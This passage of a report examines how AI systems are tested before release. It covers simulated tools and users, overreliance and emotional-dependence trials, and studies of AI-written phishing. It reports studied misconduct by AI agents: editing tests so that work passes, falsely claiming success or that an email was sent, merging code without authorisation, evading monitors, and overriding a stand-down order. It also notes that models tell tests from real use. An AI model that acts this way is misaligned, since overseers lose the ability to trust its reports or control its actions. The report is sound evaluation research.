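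*MCP-Persona* made a similar comparison for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 real interaction records, half of them failures. The researchers worked out the state of the account before each recorded call and loaded it into the simulator. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the harder problem of finding out a live account's state. Both comparisons cover only the services' responses, so they do not establish that an agent would misbehave equally often with the mock and the real service.

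Code is easier to restore than most things because version control keeps old versions of a project. A tester can load the files as they stood on a given day and run the agent's commands on them. Few organisations keep a comparable history of their calendars, permissions and chat channels. Even a perfect copy of the data would leave out some of what an agent has to respect. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, notes that its mock services can't fully reproduce informal permissions, unspoken norms or changes that other people make while the agent is working.

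With read-only access, the agent can look things up in real services but can't change them, so its own changes exist only in the simulation. If it sends a simulated email and then checks the real outbox, the message won't be there, so the simulator has to add it to the result. Reading can also cause harm, since opening a link like the one in the Slack case would send the private information in the link to whoever runs the website.

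The similarly named *ClawBench* (2026) uses live websites instead of imitations and has agents carry out tasks that change data on them. According to the paper, a sandbox gives every agent identical conditions but may lack the complexity of real sites, while real sites vary from run to run. A mistake on a live site can also affect real people, as in the Anthropic tests that reached the live internet. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes a gradual approach: first add ambiguity and tool failures to the simulator, then move selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications, and finally run a few monitored tasks in real workflows, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

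### OpenAI's internal coding sessions

Williams and colleagues combined several of these methods to replay the work of the coding agent Codex, a harder case than the ChatGPT conversations. They used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn at random from those for which they had the complete state of the code. They then gave the tool simulator four aids:

- The original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and it can adapt the result for a similar call. It can also reproduce outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. This aid is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.
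- The code as it stood at the time, including files not yet under version control, in an isolated container. If a command needs no network or outside service, the simulator can run it and return the actual output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, as examples of what a tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can find out what a request would probably have returned.

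To measure realism, the researchers had GPT-5.5 replay the last turn of sessions in which GPT-5.4 had done the work. A judge based on GPT-5.4 read the shared beginning and both versions of the last turn, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

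This is a large improvement, but several features of the test make 49.5% look better than it is. The team tuned the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which made the judge harder to fool but also fitted the simulator to that judge's weaknesses. A new judge might do better. The simulator and the judge were both GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. And because different models wrote the two versions, the judge compared the models' habits as well as the tool responses. If it rated GPT-5.5's work as more natural, that could have hidden flaws in the simulation.

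The choice of sessions also matters. The second aid requires the complete code, and an agent that negotiates with suppliers or manages a calendar has nothing equivalent. Williams and colleagues suggest restoring other kinds of files in the same way, but they tested only coding sessions.

### Why a convincing session can give the wrong rate

Even a perfect judge could not certify a failure rate. In an invented example, an outage interrupts 2% of real sessions. The agent falsely reports success in 20% of the interrupted sessions and 0.1% of the others, so the real failure rate is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.5%. If a simulator is flawless except that it never produces an outage, the simulated failure rate is 0.1%, about a fifth of the real one.

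The judge could identify the real session only when that session contained an outage, which happens in 2% of pairs, and would have to guess in the rest. The simulated session would therefore pass for real 49% of the time, almost the same rate as OpenAI's simulator. Rare events barely affect a score averaged over sessions, but they can cause most of the failures.

Conversely, an unconvincing environment can give roughly the right rate. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used Petri, in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the tool responses for the model under test. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix some code without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass, and counted how often it changed the tests anyway. They then gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.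 The share of pairs in which a judge took the audit for a real session rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

With 50 audits in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large change in behaviour. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether a situation is real or a test. This remains possible, because the judge still identified two audits in three. Still, apparent realism rose sevenfold with no clear effect on behaviour, which is a good reason not to treat one as a measure of the other. The real codebases also made inconsistent tool results slightly more common, probably because the auditor had more to keep track of.

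Comparing failure rates directly is more relevant to forecasting than the 49.5% result. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions with the tool simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. They show this in a chart but don't state the size of the error, although they do for ChatGPT. A model replaying its own sessions is also likely to stay close to the original path, where the simulator has the most to copy from.

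Outside researchers are beginning to measure how often agents misbehave in real use, which gives testers rates to compare with. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. Some agents merged code into the main branch without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. A tester could check whether a simulated environment produces these failures about as often, if the tasks are similar and the same grader scores the real and simulated sessions.

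### Realistic environments and realistic tasks

A test can also look artificial because of what it asks the agent to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish the realism of the environment, such as the user's messages and the tool responses, from the realism of the task. A request to fix a bug is a realistic task even if the file contents look made up. Using a real computer does not stop an invitation to sabotage a rival's research from looking suspicious.

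To study the environment alone, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected their staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the task in each session and had a simulator repeat it. They built the setup by inspecting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copying its tools. Most models did no better than chance when asked to pick out the simulated session, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell the institute's sabotage tests from ordinary use, often because the tests involved high stakes.

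Realistic prompts and tools do little to make an implausible scenario convincing. Kissane and colleagues also tested a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With real prompts and tools, the audits were mistaken for real use in almost no comparisons. Rewriting the scenario raised the figure to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The forum post *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit for chat. Its prompt generator made individual user messages more convincing, but the audits still looked artificial because of their narrative structure and harmful subject.

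Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tested two ways to improve on this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026). In the first, critique refinement, a copy of the model under test criticises each action the auditor plans, the auditor revises the action, and the copy picks the more realistic version. The second, DISH, runs the model inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code. The system prompt and tools then come from the software that real users run (Meridian Labs, *Dish*), whereas in a standard audit the auditor makes them up.

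On 24 mostly high-stakes coding scenarios, DISH raised the share of comparisons in which an audit passed for real from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For the other three models, the gains were only one or two percentage points and not statistically significant. The tasks could explain these low figures as much as the environment, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also re-created ordinary work.

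The researchers took 50 real Claude Code sessions from safety researchers and gave the auditor only the first user message of each. The auditor had to re-create the rest, and a copy of the model under test acted as judge, comparing the result with the original. Critique refinement raised the share of re-creations that the judge took for real by 11 to 26 percentage points on all four models. DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them but did not raise it on Claude Opus 4.7. Using both was not consistently better than using the stronger one alone. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the judge identified the re-creation in more than 80% of pairs even with the better method, although both sessions in each pair had the same task.

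This result is much worse than the one Souly and colleagues got with nearly the same design. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, but Souly and colleagues also started from a summary of the whole session, while the auditor here had one message and had to guess what the project contained. Real agent software supplies a genuine system prompt and tool definitions, but not the user's files. OpenAI's simulator had both the files and the old tool results, and its judge could only guess. The studies used different models and judges, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that the contents of the environment matter more than the software around them.

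Realism also changed which failures appeared. Across roughly 150 broader scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement made the audits longer and less blunt, and that different models reacted to the change in opposite ways. In one basic audit, GPT-5.5, which was monitoring emissions at a power station, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down after hearing that the company was about to submit falsified figures. In the more realistic version, nobody gave such an order and the manager was reachable, so the model raised a single alert through the approved channel. The number of GPT-5.5 audits that scored high for drastic initiative fell from 13 to 5.

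Claude Opus 4.8 got worse, and the number of audits in which it scored high for misreporting and related failures rose from 5 to 14. In one, it told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named people, when it had no email tool and had only written a file. The basic audits were too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

Part of the change may come from the scenarios, because critique refinement let the audits drift from their instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour fell by about as much in the audits that stayed close to their instructions. A shared test environment can therefore skew a comparison between models. The cruder environment made GPT-5.5 look worse and Opus 4.8 look better than the realistic one did.

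## Overreliance: effects that need real people and time

A tester can compare a mock mail server with the real one and fix the differences, but people are harder to copy. They matter most when testing for overreliance, which means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the user's interests warrant. In its two main forms, a person accepts wrong answers, like the doctor who has stopped checking draft prescriptions, or becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire about how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it.

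Both forms of overreliance are changes in a person that build up over many sessions, so a single reply can't reveal them. Someone who has had fifty good answers from an assistant may stop checking them, and in the tenth week may act on an error they would have caught in the first. A reply such as "I'm always here for you" may comfort one user for an evening, but another user who has read similar replies every night for months may have stopped calling friends. Most staging tests start a fresh session and end too soon for these changes to develop.

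Measuring the first form requires both the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of correct answers that they reject. In a test where the system makes no mistakes, someone who believes everything looks like an ideal user because they never reject a correct answer.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

In February 2026, Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised trial testing whether language models help the public make medical decisions. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), the trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used its normal resources, such as a search engine.

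Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial. Participants had to name a likely condition and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. VentureBeat describes one scenario about a 20-year-old student who gets a crippling headache on a night out. The text includes an important symptom, pain when looking down, and distractions such as his recent exams. The student has bleeding around the brain and should go to hospital immediately.

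| Who assessed the scenario | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full text | 94.9% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% |
| Person using their normal resources | 47.0% |
| Person using a model | at most 34.5% |

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in at most 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

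The figures for GPT-4o show roughly where the knowledge was lost. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that it scored 94.7% when given the written scenarios alone. In conversations with participants, it named a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The rate fell by about 29 percentage points between the written scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

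The first loss came largely from what people told the model. One participant with a gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Small differences in wording also mattered. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that two participants described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. One reported suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the model advised getting immediate medical help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

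The second loss came from what people did with the advice. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and participants adopted 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that the replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Participants therefore passed over some correct suggestions and adopted some wrong ones. The trial shows that a model's score alone is a poor guide to what its users will conclude, but it does not give a rate of overreliance.

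The researchers also ran the experiment with simulated patients. They told a second model to act as a patient and assess its symptoms from the scenario with an AI's help, using short messages and lay language, without drawing on medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated patients reproduced more than half of the drop from the score the models achieved alone, so they were a better guide than testing without a patient. But the simulation reversed the most important comparison. A developer who saw 60.7% with simulated patients against the control group's 47.0% would conclude that the chatbot helps people identify their condition, when real people using it did worse than the control group.

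Telling a language model not to use its medical knowledge probably has limited effect. It was trained on a lot of medical text, so it is still likely to mention the important symptoms and recognise the right diagnosis.

The 34.5% figure is not an estimate for current chatbots, because the models date from 2024, none was a reasoning model, and the researchers connected to them directly, without the instructions that a consumer product adds. A newer model may ask about more of the details that a patient doesn't think to mention. More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the models already named the condition in 94.9% of cases.

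*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip the stage where a doctor's questions turn a complaint into a clinical case. It cites a classic study in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 outpatients. The Oxford participants were spared some of this work because a doctor had written down their symptoms. Real patients have to notice their own symptoms, though they also have more reason to take care over the answer.

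### How simulated users differ from people

Developers usually build a simulated user by giving a language model a character, a goal and some facts, and letting it talk to the system under test. Some instead train a model on messages that real users wrote.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings or orders for a customer. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. In the most extreme case, the simulation understated the failure rate by about 40%.

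The simulated customers were too easy to serve. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers tended to open with a name, email address and order number, while real customers said only that they needed help with a return. When people were annoyed, they complained, while simulated customers more often tried another approach.

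Better models were not reliably better at simulating customers, and telling a model how people behave didn't make it more like them overall. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite the instructions for GPT-5-mini, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6, on a scale where people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

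Of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the check, which can't recognise, for example, that an agent was right to refuse a request. But some of these people may have relied too much on the agent, believing it had done what they asked when it hadn't. Separating the two explanations would require comparing what each person believed with what the agent changed in the database.

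Simulated users can also give an accurate average success rate while getting the rates for individual tasks wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 τ-bench tasks on which the agent averaged 50% success with simulated users, with three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. With American speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks. But among all US participants, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those with a 60% simulated success rate. Sorting tasks by five simulated runs probably exaggerates both errors, because some tasks that failed five times would succeed on a sixth try.

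How closely the simulation matched real users also depended on who the users were. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded in only 39.4% of tasks. A developer who had checked the simulation against the first group alone would have overestimated the agent's success rate with these speakers by about ten percentage points.

In both studies, people acted out a goal that the researchers gave them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) instead uses real sales conversations with known outcomes. It gives a simulator the beginning of a conversation, has it write the customer's next message, and compares where the customer's decision stands in that message with where it stands in the real one. The simulated customers sounded human but did not lose interest and leave as real ones do. This is a serious flaw for testing overreliance, since ignoring the system or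 going elsewhere is one of the main ways people protect themselves from bad advice.

Training on real conversations can make simulated users sound much more natural. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators shown 500 pairs of conversations picked out the real user 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, whereas they identified general-purpose models in over 98% of cases. But *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports a gap of about 28% in naturalness between real conversations and its best simulator. Even if TRACER's result holds more widely, it concerns how simulated users write, and one that writes like a real person can still trust an AI more or less than a real person would.

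### Whether simulated users trust as people do

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested trust by repeating the Rel-A.I. experiment with simulated users. In the original, 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, then chose whether to use the finished answer or look the matter up themselves. Depending on the topic, they relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 6% to 15% of the time when it sounded unsure.

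The simulated users behaved very differently from people. The smallest model never relied on the AI. Another, Phi-3.5-mini, relied on unsure answers about college mathematics 83.3% of the time, compared with 14.6% for people. The most accurate, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. It was also no help in choosing which subjects to study further with real participants, because its error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, while assuming no differences gave an error of 4.6.

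Wang and Hu used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading models might do better. Their only data on people were the published averages from a single study. Because Rel-A.I. never shows the finished answer, it measures willingness to rely on an AI but not whether that reliance was a mistake.

Researchers don't have a good standard of comparison for simulations of emotional dependence. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, uses simulated users, and clinicians have rated its conversations for realism. The paper cautions against relying much on those ratings, because the clinicians may have been comparing the conversations to therapy transcripts, and people talk to chatbots much more directly. More fundamentally, the simulation leaves out the harm itself, because a simulated user can write that it is lonely but has no friends to neglect or sleep to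 lose.

### Platform records and a four-week trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional dependence by combining records of real use with an experiment. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find emotional signals, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses.

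A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals, so a test with typical users would include few of the people most at risk. But usage records can't establish whether chatbot use causes loneliness, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

In the experiment Fang and colleagues describe, 981 participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

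This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the small overall fall in loneliness.

At the same daily usage, people who used either voice were less dependent than people who used text. But the voices also kept people talking longer, 6.16 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.35 for text. Comparing people at equal usage leaves out the effect of this extra time, so a developer cannot tell from the result whether adding an engaging voice would raise or lower dependence overall.

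The project's platform records include people who chose to use ChatGPT heavily for their own reasons. Its trial adds random assignment, but participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than they had to. Staging can't replace the records or the trial, because both need real people over weeks or months. Few developers wait that long. The GPT-5.1 conversations that Williams and colleagues studied run from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and their GPT-5.2 conversations begin on 11 December. A 28-day trial that started with GPT-5.1 would have ended about when GPT-5.2 arrived.

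### What longer studies have added

The most informative newer study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which reports trials with 3,534 participants. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. This let them test the effect of the model's behaviour itself, which Fang and colleagues could not do by comparing heavy and light users.

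Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. They gained no discernible benefit in psychological or social health. A one-session test would have recorded the early enjoyment but not these longer-term results. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced more attachment than the most strongly relationship-seeking ones.

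Other evidence suggests that not every sign of attachment is a danger specific to AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Without the word games for comparison, researchers could easily have blamed the companion for a habit that any pleasant daily task can create.

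Surveys can cover longer periods, but participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, which the paper links to less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but the correction depends on assumptions about people who didn't answer the second survey. The study also can't rule out that people turned to AI companions because their lives were getting worse.

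### The missed forecast for emotional reliance

Developers who replay old conversations count replies that encourage dependence, which is simpler than measuring dependence itself. Williams and colleagues' category for emotional reliance covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship between user and model, whether or not the user becomes dependent.

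Even this was hard to predict. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6. The rate in production was 32.1, three times the forecast. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 prefixes, the graders flagged about 21 replies, compared with about 64 expected at the production rate.

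One possible cause is that the simulation tests one reply at a time. In production, a slightly warmer model may draw warmer messages from the user, which lead to still warmer replies. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful gain, which counts against this explanation. But the user's messages in those extra turns must also be simulated, and a simulated user who never grows attached would hide the effect.

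The simulated environment may also have caused the error, as it did for most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Or people looking for companionship may have made up more of ChatGPT's traffic in March than in December and January.

Williams and colleagues' figures leave open how much of this threefold error comes from the environment. The prefixes can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 1.2. The rest could also come from the environment, from a change in users, or from the old model's replies in the prefixes.

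OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Replay can show whether the candidate model becomes less careful after a hundred messages, because some replayed prefixes are that long. It may miss weakening that depends on the candidate's own earlier replies. Single-question tests would miss both kinds of weakening.

### What developers can test before release

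A tester can measure how often people accept wrong answers by planting wrong answers for them to find. For example, participants might check invoices with an assistant that makes mistakes at points the tester has chosen. The tester then counts how many mistakes they accept and how many correct answers they reject. The candidate model should write the wrong answers in its own style, because the Rel-A.I. results suggest that confident wording strongly affects whether people check.

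The main bias comes from planting errors more often than the product would make them. Suppose an assistant is wrong once in 200 answers and each participant sees 20. Only about one participant in ten would see an error, so the tester might plant four in each participant's set. Someone who catches the first will probably check the other answers more carefully, and the test will then understate how often people accept errors after months of good answers. The test may also overstate acceptance, because nobody in it loses money by approving a false invoice.

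A developer can also pay people to use the candidate model for several weeks. In the University of Oxford announcement, Mahdi compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. A paid trial is the only option here that can measure a change in a person, but payment distorts how much people choose to use the system, which is one of the most important outcomes. The results also depend on who is recruited. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, so relatively few had an established habit. A developer who wants to know about heavy users has to recruit them deliberately, and then can't treat the result as an average for all users.

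The cheapest option is to count warning signs in the model's replies, such as pet names or discouraging a user from seeing friends. Phang and colleagues found that their classifiers' results correlated with what users reported in surveys, so these counts give some information about users. But using them to measure harm means assuming that more of a behaviour does more harm. In the steering trials, moderately relationship-seeking models produced more attachment than strongly relationship-seeking ones. A developer who toned a model down from strong to moderate could therefore see fewer warning signs while users became more attached.

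## Social engineering: testing deception without real victims

In social engineering, someone deliberately uses deception or pressure to get a person, or an AI agent acting for one, to do something harmful, whereas overreliance can develop without anyone meaning harm. AI creates two such risks. A criminal may use a model to deceive people, for example to write phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to make the recipient click a link or give up a password. Someone may also manipulate an AI agent into a harmful act, either in conversation or through text planted where the agent will read it, as in the Slack case.

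A tester has only one side of the conversation. If the model is the deceiver, there is no victim, and if an agent is the target, there are no people determined to get something out of it.

### What a live test would require

A scam has to succeed at several steps:

share of people harmed = share reached × share of those who believe it × share of believers who do the harmful thing

A full test of a model's social engineering would require the model to target people who had not agreed to take part, and the tester to count those who lost money or gave up passwords. Asking for consent first would warn them, and taking their money would be fraud. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which Jagatic and colleagues sent students phishing emails that appeared to come from a close friend; 72% responded, compared with 16%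 for emails from an unknown address. The researchers had not asked for consent, and many recipients felt angry and violated. Such a test can also hurt bystanders, like the friend whose name is on the message or the employer whose systems a stolen password opens.

Testers don't need an agent's consent to try to deceive it, but a live test would let strangers manipulate a system with authority over real money or records. If one of them succeeded, the company or its customers would bear the loss. Text planted on a public website to deceive the agent could also mislead other people's agents.

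### Role-players and people with something to lose

Role-play avoids most of these problems, because someone who hands over an invented password loses nothing. Schechter and colleagues tested whether role-play changes how people behave. They asked 67 customers of one bank to log in and look up details such as the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor cared about security.

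The researchers made the last three logins look increasingly unsafe. They removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, then the picture each customer had chosen to recognise the bank's real site. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page browser warning. The table shows how many people entered a password anyway, excluding those whose response the researchers could not confirm.

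| What looked wrong | Role-players | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No signs of encryption | 36 of 36 | 27 of 27 |
| Picture missing as well | 35 of 35 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Warning page | 22 of 35 (63%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Role-play nearly doubled the attack's apparent success at the warning page, but it made little or no difference at the earlier signs, which almost nobody heeded. Because the size of the error depends on the attack, a tester can't correct role-play results by dividing them by a fixed number.

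The evidence is fairly thin, because the difference between the groups is significant (p = 0.037) only when the role-players who had read about security are included, and they happened to behave least securely of all. Schechter and colleagues also left out three people who said they had entered their own passwords at the warning page, although the computer's log showed that they had not. Counting them as having entered their passwords would raise the own-account figure from 36% to 44%.

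Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argues that taking part in a study makes people more likely to ignore warnings than they would be in real life. If so, even 36% is too high. Schechter and colleagues accept that the university setting may have reassured people, but point out that someone with a bill to pay might ignore a warning that a participant would obey. The 36% is therefore not a real-world rate, but the difference between the groups is more trustworthy because everyone was in the same building and had signed the same form.

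The researchers also set themselves a useful rule for ethical deception: they could make participants feel less safe than they were, but never safer. A program on each laptop kept the connection to the bank encrypted throughout.

### Emails that nobody receives

The cheapest tests replace people with a model, which either judges how persuasive another model's messages are or plays the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that models are poor substitutes for human targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 97.25% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious, including several that had fooled people, so the attacks would have looked almost harmless in a test that used it as the victim.

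Part of the problem is how the models are prompted. They caught more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was, but employees reading their email aren't asked whether each message is suspicious. Having a model play the recipient without that question may not help much either, because the simulated users in Wang and Hu's study trusted an AI far too little or far too much, depending on the model.

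A survey that asks people to rate phishing emails removes the element of surprise. Respondents report whether they think they would click, which may differ from what they would do on a busy day.

Model judges are better suited to testing a filter, because a model-based filter makes the same judgment in production. Most of the emails in Heiding and colleagues' test addressed invented people, which did not matter because nobody had to believe the emails. The model flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but that is far too few to show how much genuine mail such a filter would block.

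### Phishing trials on unsuspecting people

Heiding and colleagues also emailed 101 people, whom they recruited with a $5 gift card, mostly around universities. The participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that these would be phishing attempts or that the researchers would record clicks. They got a full explanation afterwards. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan.

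Studies in 2023 found that AI-written phishing emails needed human editing to match an expert's. A year later, fully automated emails did as well as the expert's, with 54% of recipients clicking. The journal version of the later study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates.

In the largest follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training.

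| Type of email | Clicks, 2024 trial | Clicks, 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, edited by people | 56% | not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The 2024 rates are probably a poor guide to how people treat ordinary email. Each group had about 25 people, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 70%. The participants had also signed up for emails that matched their interests, and the emails offered them research opportunities, so clicking was close to what they had agreed to do. On the other hand, 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their gift card within a week, so some may never have seen the email.

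The 2026 trial has a more natural setting, but its rules held the rates down. Employees could not opt out of the training, and the researchers did not ask for individual consent. The administration, the data protection officers and the staff council approved the exercise on conditions. Everyone was warned that phishing emails would arrive in the coming weeks, but not exactly when, and the researchers recorded clicks only in anonymous totals. They used small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on their own computers to protect privacy and to imitate a secretive attacker. They reasonably describe their results as a lower bound.

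The same choices probably explain why AI matched the expert in 2024 but got less than half as many clicks in 2026. The human side also changed, from an expert writing one email for the whole group in 2024 to a researcher spending seven minutes on each person in 2026. Neither trial shows how persuasive the strongest current models are.

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this figure compares different kinds of employees. Only people with public information online could get a personalised email, and most recipients of the generic emails had none. Among generic-email recipients who had public information, about 7% clicked on the AI-written email and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with these rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. This second comparison is between similar people, but it is imprecise because it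 rests on a few dozen clicks.

Employees with the most public information clicked least on personalised emails, at 6.3%, compared with more than 12% for the rest. When the model had more material, it tended to paraphrase and drift away from the person's details. This result would have been hard to guess without real recipients, because a tester might assume that more data makes a better scam.

Neither trial measured harm, because the links led to a survey or a training page. The share of people who would click and then give up a password might be higher than 3.6%, which is the 10.0% who clicked multiplied by the 36% who entered their own passwords in Schechter and colleagues' study, because people who click on a phishing link are less cautious or busier than average.

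### Trust built over a week

In romance-baiting scams, the scammer befriends or courts someone over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the trust-building part in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They told 22 participants that the study was about how relationships form online and that each participant would chat with two people for seven days, but one of the two was an AI.

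On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 10 people (46%) installed it for the AI and about 4 (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

An ethics board allowed the deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging, telling people about the AI would have ruined the experiment, and no honest alternative would have worked. During the week, staff reviewed the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping them. Participants learned the truth immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted.

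Trust can still be measured with these safeguards in place, but the result is a weak guide to how much money an AI scammer could take. The apps were free, so following a recommendation cost participants nothing. Participants had also agreed to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real scammer has to hold a stranger's attention. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which could explain part of the gap.

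The final step of the scam may also work differently. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, who said that low-level workers build trust with the victim and then hand them to senior specialists, who take the money. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a realistic test of that stage.

### Scammer bots on Facebook's own software

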